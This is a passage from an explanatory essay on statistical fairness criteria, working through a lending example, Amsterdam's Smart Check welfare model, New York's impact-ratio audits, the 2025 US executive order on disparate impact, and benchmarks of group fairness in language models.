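Strictly, this supports separation, with repayment measured correctly. But the lender can't check that, because the only repayment data it has are the faulty ones. Independence can stand in for it. In any group with base rate *p*,

selection rate = *p* × (true positive rate) + (1 − *p*) × (false positive rate)

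If two groups have equal true base rates, equal error rates imply equal selection rates. In that case, if a lender approves 50% of one group and 20% of the other, its true error rates must differ between them. The lender can calculate approval rates without trusting its records of who repaid.

The strongest objection is that equal approval rates may not get loans to the applicants who would repay. Suppose the lender approves 30 more applicants from the second group. If the bias lowered everybody's score but left them in the right order, the lender should approve the next 30 in line, and 24 of them would repay if the group's true chances match the first group's. But the lender may be unable to tell from the files who has been underrated. Assume 16 of the 20 people already approved would repay, as before, so the other 34 good borrowers are scattered among the 80 rejected applicants. If the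 lender chose 30 of those 80 at random, only about 13 would repay.

Weerts and colleagues describe both situations. Lowering the threshold for one group makes sense if managers have marked down that group's job appraisals by a constant amount. It doesn't help much with a disease that shows no symptoms in one group, because doctors would treat more people without knowing which ones were ill. In the lender's case, correcting the records would be better than adjusting the rates. The lender would also need outside evidence that the groups are equal, since its own records show a difference.

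### If past injustice caused the gap

Now suppose that the records are accurate. Only 20 people in the second group would repay, because employers have long refused to hire its members for well-paid jobs. Without this exclusion the number would have been 50. A premise that leads to independence has to cover both the injustice and the lender's part in putting it right:

> People should not go without a loan because of an injustice done to them, and this lender ought to make up for it by approving both groups at the same rate.

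Many people would accept the first half and reject the second, since the lender may have had nothing to do with the exclusion.

A stronger objection applies even if the lender is willing to pay. To reach 50 approvals in the second group, the lender has to approve everyone who scored 0.2 and 10 of the people who scored 0. Of the 30 new borrowers, 4 would repay and 26 would default. Baumann and Heitz note that if such loans are harmful, fairness may have to cover the distribution of the harm as well.

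Let a loan that someone repays be worth *b* to them, and let a default do them harm *h*. A loan then helps an applicant on average only if their chance of repaying is greater than

*h* / (*b* + *h*)

If a default harms a borrower as much as a repaid loan helps one, a loan does more good than harm on average only when the chance of repayment is above a half. If each repaid loan counts as +1 and each default as −1, the original lender gives the second group 16 − 4 = 12 points per 100 applicants, while equal approval rates give it 20 − 30 = −10. The equal-rates policy was meant to compensate this group, but it leaves them worse off than if the lender had made no loans.

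Separation has the same problem. If the lender raised the second group's false positive rate from 0.05 to 0.2 to match the first group's, it would make 12 more loans to people who can't repay. If those loans do harm, the low false positive rate protected the second group, and people in the first group are the ones with a complaint.

An applicant might answer that they should decide for themselves whether a loan is worth the risk. That answer has some force for someone who has a 40% chance of repaying and knows the odds, but very little for the 10 who are certain to default. A better answer is that equal approval rates were the wrong way to act on the premise. If lower interest or a public guarantee would enable 30 more people to repay, the lender could offer loans on those terms, and equal approval rates would then harm nobody. Weerts and colleagues suggest that, at a minimum, a decision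 shouldn't worsen someone's position in an already unequal society. Independence fits the premise much better in cases like job interviews, when every candidate is qualified enough to benefit.

### If people are responsible for the gap

Finally, suppose the records are accurate and both groups have had the same schools, jobs and wages. Another 30 people in the second group could afford to repay, but would choose not to. A natural premise is:

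People who would repay a loan have an equal claim to one, but people who could repay it and would choose not to do so have no claim.

This supports equal true positive rates, which the lender already achieves, but not independence. The gap in false positive rates doesn't matter, since it concerns only people who have no claim.

The story is hard to believe. If two large groups with equal potential and equal circumstances differ by 30 percentage points, one would expect something to be causing it, even though individuals with the same opportunities make different choices. Hertweck and colleagues raise this doubt themselves. Perhaps people in the second group have learned from experience that lenders cheat them, or that a good payment record never gets them better terms. If so, they aren't fully responsible for the gap, and the case starts to resemble the one about past injustice.

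Hertweck and colleagues reply that a difference between groups can be just even if nobody chose it, as in the bedtime stories example. This preserves the conclusion about independence, but it replaces the premise about responsibility with a different and more controversial one. The new premise is also much less comfortable to explain to the four creditworthy people in the second group whom the lender turned down partly because their files resemble those of people who default.

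Real gaps probably have several causes. If faulty records accounted for 10 of the missing 30 borrowers, injustice for 15 and choice for 5, none of the standard criteria would be exactly the right target. The lender would have to decide how much of the gap to correct, and how.

### When equal shares are close to the point

In some cases the premise needs much less defence. Courts in the United States choose jurors from a pool that is supposed to represent the community. In *Taylor v. Louisiana* (1975), women were 53% of the people eligible for jury service in the district but no more than 10% of the pool, because the state left women out unless they volunteered in writing. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had objected to the make-up of the pool, even though he couldn't say that the state had treated him worse than a woman.

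Independence fits jury selection because there is no outcome to predict, such as whether someone will repay a loan or reoffend, and every eligible citizen has an equal claim to be in the pool. Including groups at equal rates is close to what it means for a pool to be representative. But the Court didn't require every jury of twelve to mirror the population, and someone still has to defend the view that juries should represent the community rather than consist of, say, the best-educated people available.

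Hertweck and colleagues offer a harder case, which also shows that independence can be appropriate where no injustice caused the gap. After a flood, an algorithm sends rescue drones where they will save the most lives. One group lives mostly in the crowded city and the other mostly in the suburbs, only because people slightly prefer to live near others like themselves. City residents are ten times as likely to be rescued. Everyone needs rescuing equally, and nobody deserves to drown for living in a suburb, so Hertweck and colleagues think fairness favours equal chances. They accept that equal chances would mean more deaths, and recommend a compromise between equal chances and the number of lives saved. Someone who thinks every life saved should count equally could reject even the compromise.

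People easily confuse equal chances in a lottery with equal results. If the town with 70 concert tickets and two equal neighbourhoods draws lots, every resident who wants a ticket has the same 35% chance. But the split will be exactly 35–35 in only about 12% of fair draws, and at least as uneven as 40–30 in about 18%. Residents have a claim to the equal chance, and the final shares are only evidence of whether they had it.

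Statistical evidence of unfairness can be very good. In December 1969, during the Vietnam War, the US government drew capsules containing birthdays to decide the order in which it would draft young men, starting with the lowest numbers. In a well-mixed draw, the expected average draft number for each month is 183.5. January birthdays averaged 201.2 and December birthdays 121.5. Officials had loaded the capsules month by month and hadn't mixed them enough, so men born late in the year were more likely to be sent to war.

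### Whether the statistic adds anything

One might conclude that all the moral weight comes from the premise. Depending on the premise about the lender, the same gap of 30 percentage points can support independence, equal true positive rates or no criterion at all. Without the premise, the gap has no moral meaning.

But a premise can't be applied without facts. Everybody in 1969 already agreed that a draft lottery should give each birthday the same chance, yet this didn't help a man born in December until someone calculated the average draft number for each month. He couldn't have detected the problem from his own number, since somebody has to get a low one. A rejected loan applicant is usually in the same position. The applicant sees one decision, and the reason given may sound sensible. Only a comparison of many decisions can show that people like them are turned down more often.

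How much a statistic adds therefore depends on what else people know. If the lender's managers have discovered that their staff record late payments unequally, they learn little from the approval rates about whether they have done wrong, though the rates may help them estimate how many people they owe an apology. If nobody has looked at the records, the approval rates may be the only reason anyone ever does. For a jury pool, the proportion of women matters in itself, not only as a clue to some further wrong, because the premise requires a representative pool.

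## Statistical criteria in laws, audits and public decisions

Lipton and Steinhardt worried that policymakers would be misled about how easy it is to build ethical requirements into machine learning, but they didn't name one who had been. Since then, governments have used several statistical criteria. One of the best-documented attempts is a welfare model in Amsterdam.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

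In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, and more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find mistakes in a larger share of cases. It also wanted to avoid another scandal like the one over childcare benefits, in which the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over that scandal in 2021.

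Amsterdam gave its code and test results to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which published an analysis. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an *MIT Technology Review* article republished by the Pulitzer Center, describes the people involved.

The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and past benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The facts didn't include sex, nationality or age. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so it could also pick up any prejudices the investigators had.

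Officials considered several criteria and chose to equalize the *false positive share*, which is the number of people in a group whom the model wrongly flags, divided by the total number of people in the group. They reasoned that needless investigations harm people and that groups should bear this burden equally. They rejected equal false discovery rates because they thought that criterion was mostly about efficiency. The officials chose a formula to fit a stated moral premise, which many research papers do not do.

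The false positive share isn't the false positive rate, which counts only people who have done nothing that needs investigating. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
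| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The figure for non-Dutch applicants was 29% higher than for Dutch applicants under the city's criterion, and their false positive rate was 70% higher. But the false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants.

The city's criterion also fits its reason less well than it seems to. In a group where a share *p* of applicants are worth investigating,

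false positive share = (1 − *p*) × false positive rate

The percentages in the table imply that *p* was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones. If the city had made the two shares exactly equal, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have been 0.53/0.40, or about 1.3, times as likely to face an investigation as a blameless Dutch one. Only blameless people can bear the burden of a needless investigation, and there were fewer of them in the non-Dutch group to share it. (The value of *p* is itself doubtful, because the city admitted that its labels depended on subjective judgement.)

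### The correction and the pilot

In 2022 the city tried the model on recent applications, and investigators checked the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. The city also tested its caseworkers, which the Pulitzer Center article describes as a rare step. The caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

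The city then *reweighted* the training data, giving more weight to non-Western applicants whose cases hadn't merited investigation and to Western applicants whose cases had, and less weight to everyone else. This made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city hadn't checked whether applicants had children.

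The impossibility theorems rule out closing all the gaps when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, but a more accurate model can narrow all of them. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in calling this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed. With the base rates above, a perfect model would have no false positives in either group and would flag 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch ones, a gap of 13 percentage points compared with 18 for the original model.

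The city had equalized one rate between a few groups in data from past applications. But Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, drew the conclusion Lipton and Steinhardt had feared, telling the reporters, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

The 2023 pilot covered nearly 1,600 live applications. This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people for investigation and was no better than the caseworkers at finding cases that deserved it. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the threshold would have reduced investigations, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

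Some of the reversal could be chance. Suppose that half the applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 88 of the 800 women and 72 of the 800 men. That is 22% more women than men, but a model equally likely to wrongly flag women and men would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. These counts are invented, and the real ones may be stronger or weaker evidence of a difference.

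De Koning wanted another 12 months to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, although the city's own analysis had found their choices biased too. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as "Out of use", but as of September 2025 its entry, *Researchworthiness*, still included the city's claim that the model treats groups "more equally" than the existing process does.

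### What residents objected to

The Participation Council, a committee of 15 advocates and benefit recipients whom the model would score, had called for an end to the experiment much earlier, in March 2022. It said the experiment affected people's fundamental rights, and it considered the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council had also persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to leave out age.

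Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council, said they wanted to know whether the model would help or harm them. Equal false positive shares can't show that, because they could be 1% or 20% in every group. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients, worried that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls" and that mistakes would be harder to correct. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, doubted that it was legitimate to judge people by data about past behaviour at all. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

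De Zwart also warned that the model might still discriminate against migrant women after the city had corrected it for migrants as a whole. A more detailed audit could check for this. The other objections are to the decision to use a model, and some apply equally to the caseworkers. Van der Vliet said her group had always considered the existing system discriminatory.

The name "fairness" did limited harm in Amsterdam. De Koning's remark shows that a good result on one criterion could be mistaken for proof that a model was fair, but the officials knew about rival criteria and gave reasons for their choice. Their formula only partly matched those reasons, and their training data didn't resemble the applications the model would be used on. Whether to use such a model was a political question, but the city council learned about the project only in the month the pilot was due to start.

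The rates themselves were useful because they revealed the first model's bias before it could affect anyone, exposed a bias among caseworkers, and gave Groot Wassink a reason to stop. Rotterdam had never tested whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Reporters tested it in 2023 and found it biased against women, parents and people whose first language wasn't Dutch, among others.

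Some Dutch disputes don't depend on rates. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment system, describes how a court in The Hague struck down a national fraud-detection system called SyRI in 2020. The court relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, so equal error rates wouldn't have answered the complaint. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on risk profiling by governments, as van Trigt (2026) reports in *Amnesty International*. Hilde Weerts, whose work on Goodhart's law came up earlier, finds it hard to say whether governments should stop using algorithms to detect fraud. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she suggests it might be better to prevent fraud.

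But comparing rates can expose a problem that is hard to see in individual cases. In October 2026 Dutch journalists revealed an internal analysis by the benefits agency UWV. It found that the agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly, according to *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The social affairs minister asked for a thorough investigation. The agency's board had had the analysis since December, so measuring the gap hadn't been enough to get the minister to act.

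### New York's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a "bias audit" within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. The audit must report an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two.

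The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing the Audits* that the four-fifths rule uses the same ratio. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants in place of the selection rate.

The version for scores can miss a disparity in who is selected. Suppose 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women score above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the ten applicants with the highest scores, all ten could still be men.

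Like the formula named after disparate impact, the ratio leaves out the employer's justification and the alternatives, and the audit doesn't have to examine them. The audit also doesn't cover age, disability or pregnancy. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so under that law an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.4 can publish the number and keep using the tool.

News reports from 2023, quoted by Gerchick and colleagues, suggested a much stronger requirement, that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist" or "is free from racial and gender bias". The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) notes that people commonly call the law the "AI Bias Law". This is better evidence that names mislead people than Lipton and Steinhardt offered, although the misleading name here is "bias audit", which the city itself used, rather than the fairly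 modest "impact ratio".

By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits after hundreds of hours of searching. The audits covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, even though nearly all of those companies use software to process applications. The small number of audits doesn't necessarily mean that many employers broke the law, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law applies to their tools. Gerchick and colleagues cite an earlier study by Wright and colleagues, in which 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule.

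Published ratios can mislead because many applicants don't state their sex or race. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men, 45 of 100 women and 40 of another 100 people whose sex the employer doesn't know. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. If the last group consists of 50 men, 30 of whom advance, and 50 women, 10 of whom advance, the true rates are 80/150 for men and 55/150 for women, and the ratio is only 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a violation of the four-fifths rule in this way.

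In December 2025 the state comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city agency has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, more staff and a data analysis division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among the agency's priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes a broader effort by the city to regulate how AI affects workers.

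An impact ratio is a reasonable first check, and the main mistake was to accept it as an audit of bias. The results employers published have still been useful to outsiders. Gerchick and colleagues needed them to build a public dataset, which they used to show how much the missing applicants could matter.

### Equality of opportunity by executive order

While New York was requiring employers to calculate impact ratios, the federal government was moving away from the disparate-impact approach. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy". Taft's *Executive Order 14281* says the order aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says agencies are to give such cases low priority and review pending ones. The Attorney General is to repeal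 or amend the disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, which forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The Attorney General must also determine whether federal authority overrides state laws, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive order targets disparate impact liability*.

The order promises "equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes", in a passage quoted by the news site Townhall, and favours a "colorblind society". Hardt and colleagues use a similar phrase, "equal opportunity", to mean equal true positive rates. The same employer can meet one of these standards and fail the other.

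Suppose 50 people in each of two groups could do a job well, and the employer hires those who have a high school diploma. In the first group 40 have one, and in the second only 15 do. The true positive rates are 0.8 and 0.3, so the employer violates the formula called "equal opportunity". But everybody faced the same rule, and if the employer meant no harm, the order's supporters could say that everyone had the same opportunity. The employer could satisfy the formula by waiving the diploma for some people in the second group because of their race, which the order opposes. Someone who agrees with Rawls would also ask why so few people in the second group finished school.

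There is no sign that the formula misled whoever wrote the order, and the phrase "equal opportunity" is much older than the formula. Confusing the two could still cause trouble later. A company might advertise that its hiring tool guarantees "equal opportunity" because the true positive rates match across races, and an official who supports the order might not realize that the tool uses a separate cutoff for each race.

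The order seems to treat the legal doctrine as if it required equal selection rates. SHRM's *New Executive Order Seeks to Limit Disparate-Impact Liability* quotes the order's claim that disparate-impact liability "mandates, rather than proscribes, discrimination". That criticism would be fair if the doctrine forbade every gap in selection rates, whatever the reasons for it, but it forbids only unjustified gaps. Supporters of the order could reply that employers who fear lawsuits will aim for equal numbers anyway. New Haven's decision to throw out its firefighters' exam results suggests that this fear can change what employers do.

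L&E Global's *USA* (2025) points out that an executive order can't repeal a statute, which is one reason the order on disparate impact has less reach than its wording suggests. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, as Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* recounts, so employees can still sue. The order matters more where people depend on the government to act for them. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close the remaining complaints that rested only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. The Supreme Court had ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that only the government, not private citizens, could enforce those regulations.

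These changes make it less likely that anyone will investigate a gap. In *Griggs*, a gap led the Court to ask whether the diploma rule was related to the job.

### Language models that treat everyone alike

The order's ideal of colourblindness has a counterpart in tests of language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 benchmarks, or sets of test questions, for measuring fairness in these models. A model could do well on 32 of them by treating all groups identically. One of the 32, DiscrimEval, describes people who apply for loans or jobs and changes only their age, sex or race. Any difference in the chance of a "yes" counts as discrimination.

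That test is sensible for loans but works badly for questions whose true answer differs between groups. In 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, and Wang and colleagues found that Claude said the military's fitness requirements were the same for men and women. They argue that researchers have confused treating groups differently with treating them unjustly.

They wrote eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half the questions and treats them alike in the other half. Four benchmarks are about facts, such as which religious groups face persecution in a country. One legal question asks which headwear a shop with a no-hats rule could refuse to allow at a job interview, a baseball cap or a hijab. The shop could refuse the cap but not the hijab, because employers must accommodate religious practice.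 The other four involve values, such as which false assumptions about people do more harm.

Two scores summarize the results. Let *A* be the number of questions on which the model correctly picks out one group, and let *W* be the number on which it picks out a group although it should have treated both alike. Then

- difference awareness = *A* / 1,000
- contextual awareness = *A* / (*A* + *W*)

A model that picks the right group 700 times and wrongly singles out a group 300 times scores 0.7 on both measures, while random guessing scores 1/3. A model that always answers "no difference" scores 0 on difference awareness, however well it does on the older tests.

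Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on the older fairness tests but rarely reached 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. The scores are out of date because today's models are far more capable, but the older tests still can't detect the failures that the new ones found.

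The researchers also tried standard prompts for reducing bias, such as asking the model to avoid stereotypes. These lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in some occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences also led them to distinguish between groups when they shouldn't.

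The formula is mostly at fault here. Developers can easily swap "man" for "woman" in a question and check whether the answer changes, so this became the usual test even where the answer ought to change. Calling the result "fairness" made the test's limits harder to see. But the name "difference awareness" can also mislead. One of the new benchmarks includes the question of whether more should be done to recruit Black Americans into occupations where they are underrepresented. Someone who opposes affirmative action would answer "no" and get a low score for awareness, although they may be aware of the difference and disagree about what to do. Wang and colleagues accept that people may hold other values, and advise users to choose the benchmarks that suit their purpose and not to average the scores.

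Their results also depend on measuring rates. Showing that prompts meant to remove bias were making models deny real differences took thousands of questions, and a decision about which of them should have the same answer for everybody. A single answer about hijabs, correct or incorrect, wouldn't have shown this.
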